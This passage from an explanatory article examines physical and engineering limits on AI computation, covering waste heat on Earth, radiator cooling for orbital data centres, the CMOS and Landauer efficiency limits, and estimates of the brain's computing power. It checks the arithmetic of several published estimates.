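Sandberg worked out two designs that handle heat in opposite ways. *Zeus* is a solid ball of diamond-like material with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, kept at 4 kelvin. *Uranos* is a swarm of separate structures around a Sun-like star, as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun.

| | Zeus | Uranos |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 9,000 km | 150 million km |
| Temperature | 4 K | 395 K |
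| Power | 10¹⁰ W | 3 × 10²⁵ W |
| Bits erased per second, at most | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Average delay between distant parts | 0.04 s | 660 s |
| Switching cycles during that delay | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |

Zeus is far more unified than Uranos, but it can radiate only about as much power as ten large power stations produce, because a surface at 4 kelvin gives off very little heat, so it has to compute almost entirely reversibly. Uranos can erase about 3 × 10¹³ times as many bits, but it has delays of eleven minutes. Sandberg suggests combining them, with cold bodies like Zeus storing data and a hot swarm processing it.

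Wiring takes up most of Zeus. Each processor is a cube 0.3 millimetres wide with about a hundred links, only one in a hundred of them long. The long links still fill about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick on the surface. Sandberg gives Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ processors and up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second, but the layer has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ processors. These would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each performed one per picosecond. He expects each processor to be a cluster of many smaller ones, which would raise that total.

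His third design, *Chronos*, shows that a small machine isn't necessarily unified. It is a ball of nuclear matter 100 kilometres in radius, which light crosses in under a millisecond. But its parts would switch so quickly that a signal would take 3 × 10²⁰ cycles to travel that radius, making it less unified than Uranos. Sandberg proposed rapid rotation to keep Chronos from collapsing, but that could not work because a ball of its mass would become a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres.

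### How much heat the Earth can lose

The Earth also has to radiate away whatever heat its computers produce. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that all human energy use releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. In their simple model of the planet's heat balance, warming the planet by one degree takes about 3.3 watts per square metre, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts in total. About 200 of the one-kilowatt machines for every person alive would produce that much heat.

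This provides a check on Stiefel and Coggan's estimates. A superintelligence that drew 10¹⁵ watts would warm the Earth by about 0.6 degrees through its heat alone. The machine that outdoes all human brains combined would draw 8 × 10²⁴ watts and could not exist on Earth. To radiate that much power, the planet's surface would have to reach about 23,000 kelvin, several times hotter than the Sun's surface.

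Solar panels add heat to the Earth only by absorbing sunlight that the ground and clouds would have reflected, because the rest would have warmed the Earth anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black panels add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight they collect. At 20% efficiency, that is 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. Panels on ground that is already dark add almost no extra heat.

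### Two countdowns from 2026

Some recent papers conclude that heat from AI will soon become a planetary emergency. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. If energy use grows at a constant rate r, the time left is

t = k/r, where k = ln(energy use at the limit ÷ energy use today)

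They find that k is about 10. This gives 1,000 years at 1% growth, 333 years at 3% and 67 years at 15%, their estimate of AI's recent growth rate.

The 67-year estimate comes from applying AI's growth rate to all human energy use. By the paper's own figures, AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and even that appears to include data centres of every kind. That share is about 50 gigawatts, or 1/400 of total energy use. If only this part grew at 15% a year, k would be about 16 and the limit would be 107 years away.

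That correction adds only 40 years, because exponential growth soon makes up for a small start. The assumption that growth never slows matters much more. If AI's energy use grew at 15% for 20 years and all energy use then grew at 2%, the limit would be about 500 years away. Nachtrieb and Smith list factors that could slow growth, including rising electricity prices and more efficient hardware, but leave these out of the calculation. Their result is a sound argument that energy use on Earth cannot grow at 15% a year for a century, but it gives no reason to expect growth to continue at that rate.

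Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, announce a much shorter countdown of 6.5 years. They calculate it in three steps:

1. The Earth is 0.3 °C below a warming of 1.5 °C, which they treat as the threshold of ecological collapse.
2. Warming the climate system by 1 °C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 1.42 × 10²³ joules remain.
3. The Earth currently absorbs 2.19 × 10²² joules a year more than it radiates. Dividing gives 6.5 years.

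This calculation has no term for AI. It holds the Earth's energy imbalance constant, and Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause of that imbalance and that heat from AI is currently a minor factor. Switching off every data centre would remove about 50 gigawatts of direct heat and lengthen the countdown by roughly four hours. The carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply data centres is a separate and more serious problem.

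They also warn that runaway growth in AI could cut the time to the threshold to four or five years. To reach it in five years, AI would have to release an average of about 200 terawatts of heat, ten times all human energy use today. Even if data centres doubled their power every year from 50 gigawatts, they would release only about 0.2% of the heat required.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), the first paper in the series, argues more plausibly that AI could save more energy than it uses, for example by finding better routes for 40,000 large ships. But cheaper production might then raise demand and use up some of the savings, which economists call a *rebound effect*. If demand rises so much that total energy use increases, they call it the *Jevons paradox*. The paper sketches curves for four possible futures that differ in how society uses the savings. These curves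 are illustrations rather than forecasts, so they cannot show whether the savings or the rebound would be larger.

### Cooling computers in orbit

Moving computers into space would keep their heat away from the Earth. But a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the formula for radiation applies again. A satellite can make up for this by using large, thin radiators and running hotter. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) calculates that 40 kilowatts at 370 kelvin needs about 38 square metres of radiating surface, or a 19-square-metre panel that radiates from both sides. The example machine would need 2.2 square metres at 300 kelvin but only 0.9 at 370. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) finds that raising the temperature from 350 to 385 kelvin shrinks the radiator by a factor of 1.46, provided the chips can tolerate the heat.

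These are ideal figures. Sunlight and infrared radiation from the Earth also warm the radiator, and *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that both change as the satellite moves in and out of the Earth's shadow. The software might have to schedule heavy computation for the cooler parts of each orbit.

Radiators also add mass. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that lightweight carbon-fibre panels could reject 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for radiators of the International Space Station's era. Nobody has yet deployed such panels at the scale of a data centre. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) gives a slightly higher figure of 400 watts per kilogram, based on a preliminary design in which a five-kilogram radiator rejects two kilowatts at about 80 °C. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via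 Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes avoiding separate radiators by spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels. Like flattening the one-kilogram ball into a sheet, this puts the chips further apart.

According to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), SpaceX envisions doing this with a million satellites generating 120 gigawatts, more than twice what the world's data centres drew in 2024. At 370 kelvin they would need about 113 square kilometres of radiating surface, or 113 square metres per satellite. This is physically possible, but the radiators would be a large part of what SpaceX has to launch. Forethought's figures imply that the example machine would need a radiator of three to six kilograms, several times the mass of the computer it cools.

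## How much room is left above today's hardware

The AI chips of 2026 could become roughly a hundred times more energy-efficient before CMOS, the transistor technology they use, reaches its estimated limit. The Landauer bound, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit, leaves room for another two to four orders of magnitude beyond that. The exact figure depends on how many bits a chip erases for each floating-point operation (FLOP), which depends on the circuit design. Published estimates differ mostly because they assume different circuits.

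### Rated and achieved efficiency

Rubin, NVIDIA's newest AI chip, was entering full production in 2026. NVIDIA rates it at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power at about 1.8 kilowatts. The H100 dates from 2022, so comparing it with Rubin shows how much chips changed in four years.

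| Number format | H100, FLOP per joule | Rubin, FLOP per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.6-fold |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 9.7 × 10¹² | 3.4-fold |
| 4-bit | not supported | 1.9 × 10¹³ | |

NVIDIA also advertises a 4-bit speed of 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but this *sparse* rating assumes that the chip can skip many of the numbers because they are zeros. The table uses *dense* ratings, which assume no skipping. The table also leaves out the energy used by the rest of the data centre. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips implies 1.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit FLOP per joule, more than a quarter below the figure for the chip alone.

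At Rubin's rated efficiency, the one-kilogram machine with its one-kilowatt supply would perform 9.7 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per second.

Real programs fall well short of the ratings. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured the speed and power of the B200 and B300, two NVIDIA chips from the generation before Rubin. On ViT-Large, an image-recognition model with about 300 million parameters, the B200 processed 5.11 images per joule with 16-bit numbers. The model divides each image into 196 pieces, and each piece takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so an image takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The chip therefore achieved about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, a little over a quarter of its rating.

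That was a favourable case. On ConvNeXt-Base, another image model, which consists of many small operations, the newer B300 processed 2.9 images per joule, against 8.8 for the B200. The B300 drew just 36% of its permitted power, which suggests that it was idle much of the time. Zand and colleagues suspect immature software but could not rule out delays in sending it work. In another test, a language model took 2.1 times as long to begin answering on one set of B300 chips as on another, only because the two sets used different versions of the program that ran the model.

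Software can also make a chip that is already busy more efficient. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a way to multiply 32-bit matrices on a GB200 chip by combining 16-bit operations. The method was about 40% more energy-efficient than the chip's own 32-bit arithmetic, and a user can switch it on with a single setting.

### From erasures to FLOP

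At 300 kelvin, the Landauer bound allows 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Dividing this by the number of erasures per FLOP gives the maximum FLOP per joule.

Davidson and colleagues assume 10 bit erasures per 8-bit FLOP. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses about 8 bits, and they add a little for intermediate steps. This assumption is demanding because the circuit must clear nearly all its intermediate results without erasing them. A fully reversible circuit could keep its inputs and erase even less, so 10 erasures is not a physical minimum.

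An ordinary circuit overwrites the output of every gate. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses as a reference design a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. A full adder consists of five simple gates and a half adder of two, so the multiplier has 64 gates. The gate count grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, to about 250 for 8-bit numbers and 1,000 for 16-bit ones. Control circuits might increase the count another tenfold.

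The table shows what these assumptions mean for 8-bit arithmetic. The last row adds the assumption that each erasure uses 73 times the Landauer bound, because a simple switch needs that much energy to make only one error in 10²² erasures.

| Erasures per 8-bit FLOP | FLOP per joule, at most | One-kilowatt machine, FLOP per second | Ceiling divided by Rubin's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10²² | 3.6 million |
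| 250 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 140,000 |
| 2,500 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 14,000 |
| 2,500, at 73 times the bound | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 200 |

The same law of physics thus allows either a 200-fold improvement or one of several millionfold. Only a design that avoids most erasures inside each operation and recovers the energy it uses to prevent errors could approach the figure in the top row.

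### A model of the CMOS limit

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become if circuits continue to lose their signal energy each time they switch, as they do today. They considered the energy used to switch transistors and charge wires, and the energy lost to leakage. Their estimate is for calculations with 4-bit numbers, the shortest that AI chips commonly use.

| Quantity | Range | Where the ends of the range come from |
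|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | About 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound, to keep errors rare |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier with a tenth of its transistors active, or ten times the transistors with all of them active |
| Wire capacitance | 0.02 to 0.2 picofarads per millimetre | A tenfold improvement, or no improvement |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing between transistors |
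| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | The lowest practical value they could justify, or an industry forecast |

Multiplying the energy per switch by the number of switches gives the switching energy, which implies an efficiency between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule. To judge the overhead in a real chip, Ho and colleagues divided the H100's transistor count by the number of 16-bit FLOP it performs per clock cycle, which gave about 148,000 transistors per FLOP. If a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, each FLOP still uses ten times as many transistors as a bare multiplier needs.

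The model calculates the energy for **wires** by multiplying the energy of charging one wire, which depends on its capacitance, length and voltage, by the number of wires, which it assumes is one per switch. The ranges in the table give about 2 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. (The upper end printed in the paper is 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but the paper's own inputs give ten times that, and a later passage uses the higher figure.) Voltage matters most because the energy is proportional to its square, so lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 volts cuts the energy by a factor of 36. According to some of the research behind the model, circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, and according to one analysis, practical chips need 0.5.

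Leakage turned out to be small enough to ignore, except possibly in the most optimistic cases, where everything else uses almost no energy. With an older type of transistor, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would leak 520 watts, about three-quarters of the H100's power limit. With FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that replaced the older type, it would leak about 0.01 watts.

Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP for switching and nearly the same for wires, which together would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because in most draws one of the two terms is much larger than the other and makes up most of the total.

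They converted this to 16-bit numbers by assuming that energy grows with the square of a number's length in bits, so numbers four times as long take 16 times the energy. The result was 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's rating. Their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times, which covers one standard deviation, a factor of five, either way. By their model, there is about a one in three chance that the true limit lies outside that range.

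The largest omission is memory. The model counts only wires of the kind found inside an arithmetic unit, and its central estimate is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per 4-bit FLOP. Fetching a 4-bit number from main memory takes about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules on present hardware, according to Ho and colleagues. A chip at the limit would have to use each number about 90,000 times before arithmetic took as much energy as the fetch. Most programs would therefore never come near the limit unless memory also improved enormously.

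The model excludes circuits that recover their signal energy, such as Frank's adiabatic CMOS, as well as optical links and chips that compute inside their memory. Any of these could exceed the model's limit.

### How long the room would last

Rubin has narrowed the gap. In 16-bit arithmetic, the central limit is now about 130 times the best rating, down from 207 for the H100. The ratio is about 120 for 8-bit numbers and 240 for 4-bit ones. The 4-bit gap is wider because halving the number length cuts the energy to a quarter in the model, but only to half on Rubin.

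If efficiency improves by a fraction r each year, closing a factor-of-G gap takes ln G/ln(1 + r) years. The number of years depends heavily on r.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Years to close a 130-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Epoch AI's long-run trend for leading chips | 14 |
| 29% | A doubling every 2.7 years | 19 |
| 12% | H100 to Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic | 42 |

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives the first two rates as if they were equal, but 40% a year means doubling every 2.1 years. Its comparison of the B200 with the 2020 A100 implies about 32% a year. At 40% a year, chips would reach the limit of 50 to 1,000 times the H100 between 10 and 19 years from now. Even a fivefold error in the limit would move that date by only five years.

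AI hardware may improve more slowly in the future because the main source of its past gains appears to be running out. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), William Dally of NVIDIA estimated that AI hardware became 1,250 times more efficient between 2012 and 2024, a gain of about 81% a year. He attributed the gains to shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4 rather than to smaller transistors. He called this source "largely mined out" and expected the next gains to come from skipping zeros and packing chips closer together. Epoch AI also sees little or no room for numbers shorter than 4 bits.

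*The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a blogger's review of his own 2021 forecasts, reports an estimate, made with the help of an AI model, that efficiency in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic rose about 2.9-fold over four years, or 30% a year. The estimate compares efficiency within the same number format, so it excludes gains from switching to shorter numbers. The review also finds that on-chip memory had almost stopped shrinking. TSMC, the company that makes most AI chips, had a 3-nanometre process with memory cells the same size as those in its 5-nanometre process.

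Still, specialised chips are already more energy-efficient than Rubin. The workshop proceedings cite a 5-nanometre test chip for 4-bit arithmetic that performed up to 95.6 × 10¹² operations per joule. This is about five times Rubin's rating and a fiftieth of the central CMOS limit, although a test chip does not have to do everything a commercial one does.

Ho and colleagues also calculated how large an AI training run could become at the limit. A run that used as much energy in a year as the world did in 2021, about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, could perform roughly 10³⁵ 16-bit FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run of known size took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ceiling is a few hundred million times higher, but training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and would reach it in about 12 years at that pace.

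### IBM's 0.7-nanometre chip technology

In June 2026, IBM (2026) announced what it called the first chip technology below one nanometre. The design, *nanostack*, stacks transistors in two layers. It fits nearly 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice as many as IBM's 2-nanometre technology of 2021. IBM projects that nanostack chips could be either up to 50% faster or up to 70% more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre ones.

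IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* explains that 0.7 nanometres, or 7 angstroms, labels a generation of manufacturing rather than a physical width, although the article also describes the transistors as 0.7 nanometres wide.

If 70% more efficient means 1.7 times as many operations per joule, the gain from stacking transistors equals about 19 months of progress at 40% a year. IBM expects that production could begin within five years, up to a decade after it announced the 2-nanometre technology. Stacking therefore continues the progress of CMOS but is far too small a step to sustain the trend alone. It also does not raise the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, because the circuits still lose their signal energy when they switch.

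IBM demonstrated working inverters (NOT circuits), but its efficiency figure for a full chip is a projection. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that the team was still working on thermal noise and on fitting the technology into existing systems.

IBM Research also estimates that an AI chip using the technology could reach 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times the 1,500 trillion it gives for popular chips today. It does not state the number format. Rubin is already rated at 17,500 trillion for 8-bit operations, so the estimate is little help in judging how far chips can go.

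The more useful result may be in memory. IBM reports a 40% improvement in the density of on-chip memory cells, after years of almost no progress. IBM's research director, Jay Gambetta, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that larger on-chip memories reduce the need to fetch data from outside the chip.

### Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude

In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought asked how far AI could progress if only physical limits constrained it. They measured progress in effective compute and call the result a rough research note.

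| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | 6 | Chips reach the Landauer bound with 10 erasures per 8-bit FLOP |
| Chip production using energy on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold |
| Chip production using all the Sun's output | 9 more | The energy supply rises another billionfold |
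| Software | 12 | Training becomes between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ times more efficient |

The energy efficiency of chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude, according to an estimate thatompares a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule with 10¹³ for the hardware of the time. The exact ratio is 6.5 orders, rounded down to 6. The hardware figure was about twice the B200's 8-bit rating, but Rubin has since caught up with it. The assumption that each FLOP requires 10 bit erasures matters more. With 250 erasures the estimate falls to about five orders, and with 2,500 to about four.

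**Energy on Earth.** The two factors multiply to 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, or roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts. Multiplying that by 300,000 gives a ceiling of about 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts. That much heat would warm the Earth by about one or two degrees if all of it were new. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which leaves 4.5 to 5 orders of magnitude of room below that ceiling.

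The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 10¹⁶ times the power of those data centres. The estimate of 14 orders of magnitude for Earth and space together is therefore about two orders below the limit set by the Sun's energy output. This limit doesn't account for whether anyone could build enough solar collectors and chips to use that energy.

**Software.** Davidson and colleagues estimated that a human's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP and assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each FLOP in GPT-6 were as useful as one in the brain, people would learn 10⁵ times more efficiently than GPT-6. They added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to this gap because better teaching material and better algorithms could outdo the brain. Their figure for GPT-6 is 200 times the compute of the largest training run whose size is known. Using that run instead reduces the first gap from 5 orders of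 magnitude to 2.7, and the total from 9–15 to about 7–13.

The total of 32 orders of magnitude combines physics with less certain estimates. The energy needed to erase a bit and the Sun's output come from physics. The number of erasures per FLOP, AI's future share of electricity and the amount of sunlight worth collecting are judgements about engineering and economics. The 12 orders of magnitude from software don't follow from any physical law, and the brain provides only a rough comparison.

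Chips and software together make up 18 of the 32 orders of magnitude, and neither requires more energy. This supports the view that a more capable machine need not consume more. The lower estimates, four orders from chips and seven from software, still total 11. But most of this room comes from the software estimate, which is the least certain part.

### Dettmers and Fu on the end of GPU progress

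Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that practical limits are much closer. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100 and Rubin, have essentially stopped improving. His argument runs as follows:

1. Useful computation needs both arithmetic and the movement of data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but do far less for memory, which already takes up almost all the area of a chip.
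2. GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and finally 4-bit numbers.
3. Any further change of number format is a trade-off, which either saves memory but slows the computation or does the reverse.
4. Better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres still help, but they will run out in 2026 or 2027.
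5. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing computation. Better GPUs used to offset the cost, and without them the cost grows exponentially too.

From this he concluded in December 2025 that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained.

Dan Fu, who leads research on *kernels* at Together AI, replied within a week. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his reply, leading training runs used only about 20% of the FLOP their chips could perform, and running a finished model often used less than 10%. Training with 4-bit numbers could bring further gains. Fu also pointed out that existing models were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest clusters, which have over 100,000 chips each.

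The evidence since Dettmers's essay is mostly against him on whether GPUs still improve. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips continued the trend. Rubin came after his essay, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that its 4-bit training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's. Rubin also draws more power, so the gain per joule is a little over twofold. This gain did not require a new number format, because Blackwell already had 4-bit arithmetic.

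His claim about trade-offs has better support. The B300 performs about 1.25 × 10¹² 64-bit FLOP per second, compared with 37 × 10¹² for the B200, and Zand and colleagues found that a physics program that needs 64-bit numbers ran 16 times slower on the newer chip. Rubin's small gain in 16-bit arithmetic shows the same priority for short numbers. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that the B200 trained AI models with only 32% better energy efficiency than the H200, the previous generation's chip.

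NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims a gain of up to 50-fold between the same two generations for running DeepSeek-R1, a very large language model. That figure includes the effects of faster links between chips and of shorter numbers. The company projects up to another tenfold gain for Rubin racks. The chip's own gain in FLOP per joule supplies a factor of about 2.3, so memory, links and software would have to supply the other factor of about 4.3. Dettmers was therefore right that much of the remaining progress lies in the rack, but if the projection holds, that progress had not run out by 2026.

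Measurements from 2026 also support Fu's figures for unused capacity. Zand and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on eight B200 chips and got about 11,000 tokens per second. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, this is about 9% of the chips' combined rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. A single chip reached about 25% of its rated speed, so much of the loss came from dividing the model among eight chips.

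But better software could save less energy than low utilisation suggests. In the ViT-Large test, the B200 performed about a quarter of its rated FLOP while drawing 97% of its permitted power. To do four times the work within the same power limit, it would have had to use less energy per FLOP, for instance by moving less data. The gain is also limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply the useful work by five, about as much as five years of progress at 40% a year.

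The one or two years Dettmers gave scaling end between December 2026 and December 2027, and scaling continued through the first. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those that existed when he wrote. Spending has also risen steeply, which fits his point about costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. How long companies can keep increasing this spending depends on what the extra computation earns them. The limits of CMOS are too far away to stop the increase within his two years.

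## Using the human brain as a yardstick

The human brain runs on 12 to 20 watts. It was long the only known example of general intelligence, so estimates of the power such intelligence needs had to start there. Some people conclude from the brain that intelligence can take very little power. Others calculate how much power a computer would need to imitate a brain, and conclude that a superintelligence would need more than humanity produces. The same formula gives anything from 14 watts to nearly 10²⁵ watts, depending on how much computing the brain is assumed to do.

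### How many bits 20 watts can erase

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer bound is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so the brain, which uses 20 watts, could perform at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. The one-kilogram machine has 50 times the power and is slightly cooler, so its limit is 52 times as high. Sandberg's blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives 1.6 × 10²² for the brain, but only because it uses less than half the correct value for the bound.

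Neurons affect one another through connections called *synapses*. With 100 billion neurons and 8,000 synapses each, the ceiling comes to 8.4 million bit erasures per synapse per second. Running the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the electric currents in a neuron, takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second. A computer that ran it for every synapse on 20 watts could erase only seven bits per FLOP, while even an ordinary 8-bit multiplier erases about 250 bits per multiplication. Sandberg takes this kind of comparison as a sign that synapses are efficient, but it could also mean that the model includes far more detail than thinking requires. He points out that a simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes about a hundredth of the computation.

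Much of the brain's energy goes into upkeep rather than signals. By the figures Sandberg cites, 38% maintains the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells, and 13% goes into *spikes*, the electrical pulses that neurons send. If the average neuron fired more than about three times a second, the brain would use more energy than it normally does. Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues estimate that effortful tasks take only 5% more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). That is about one watt on top of the 19 or so that the brain needs at rest.

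How close the brain comes to the Landauer bound depends on what counts as an operation. Sandberg cites a theoretical study of simple model neurons in which the network lost about one bit of information about its past with each spike. At one spike per neuron per second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, so the brain's power use would be 11 orders of magnitude above the bound. If each of the 10¹⁵ signals arriving at synapses every second counts as one bit instead, the gap is about seven orders.

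### Carlsmith's range

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to express the brain's abilities in FLOP per second. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is a plausible range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

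His main method is to estimate what it takes to reproduce the signals that cells send one another, while leaving out whatever happens inside a cell without affecting its signals. The summary he wrote, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the steps:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second.
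2. A simple model of what one arriving spike does takes about 1 FLOP. Allowing up to 100 for possible complications gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
3. Each of the 10¹¹ neurons also has to "decide" whether to fire. Models of this take between 100 and a million FLOP per second per neuron, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ again.
4. Learning, chemical signals and other slower processes matter to the brain's performance but probably do not add much to the total.

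The last step is the least certain. Carlsmith also notes that some very detailed models of single neurons would imply about 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

Carlsmith checked the range by looking at parts of the brain whose work computers can already imitate. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output more accurately imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the retina's task needs.

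Another of his methods starts from the Landauer bound. A brain running on 20 watts could erase only about seven bits per FLOP at 10²¹ FLOP per second, but 6.7 million at 10¹⁵. His main range is therefore well within the bound, while 10²¹ FLOP per second is close to the maximum for a brain that erases bits in the ordinary way.

The estimate is of how much computation is *enough* to run a mind. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a new one but not whether a better design would need fewer. The estimate also excludes training, which takes much more computation than running an AI system.

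At Rubin's rated efficiency for 16-bit numbers, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes about 450 watts, or 23 times the brain's power. The one-kilogram machine could therefore run about two brains' worth of computation on its kilowatt. It could run more than 200 if the brain's computation is at the low end of Carlsmith's range, but only about 2 percent of one brain if it is at the high end.

### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

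Stiefel and Coggan get their estimates of about 10¹⁵ and 8 × 10²⁴ watts from one formula:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the brain's power use, 12 watts, f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work, and G is the number of human brains whose combined ability the machine has to match. The margin of superiority, s, is 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

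They calculated f from the mouse brain simulation, which was part of the Swiss Blue Brain Project.

1. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and one second of activity took more than eight hours to compute.
2. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so the same simulation would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. Dividing by the brain's 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸. Stiefel and Coggan print 9 × 10⁸.
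4. The simulation ran 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Multiplying by this gives f = 6.8 × 10¹², where they have 2.7 × 10¹³.

Their f is therefore four times too large given their own inputs. They also calculate that simulating one second of human thought would take 7.7 × 10¹³ joules. Dividing that by the 12 joules a brain uses in a second gives 6.4 × 10¹², which confirms the discrepancy.

The correction alone doesn't overturn their argument against superintelligence. Setting G = 1 lowers the result from 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts to 2.4 × 10¹⁴, still about 12 times all human energy use. Carlsmith's estimates change the result far more. The table shows the result for each estimate, using Rubin's 16-bit rating in the last three rows.

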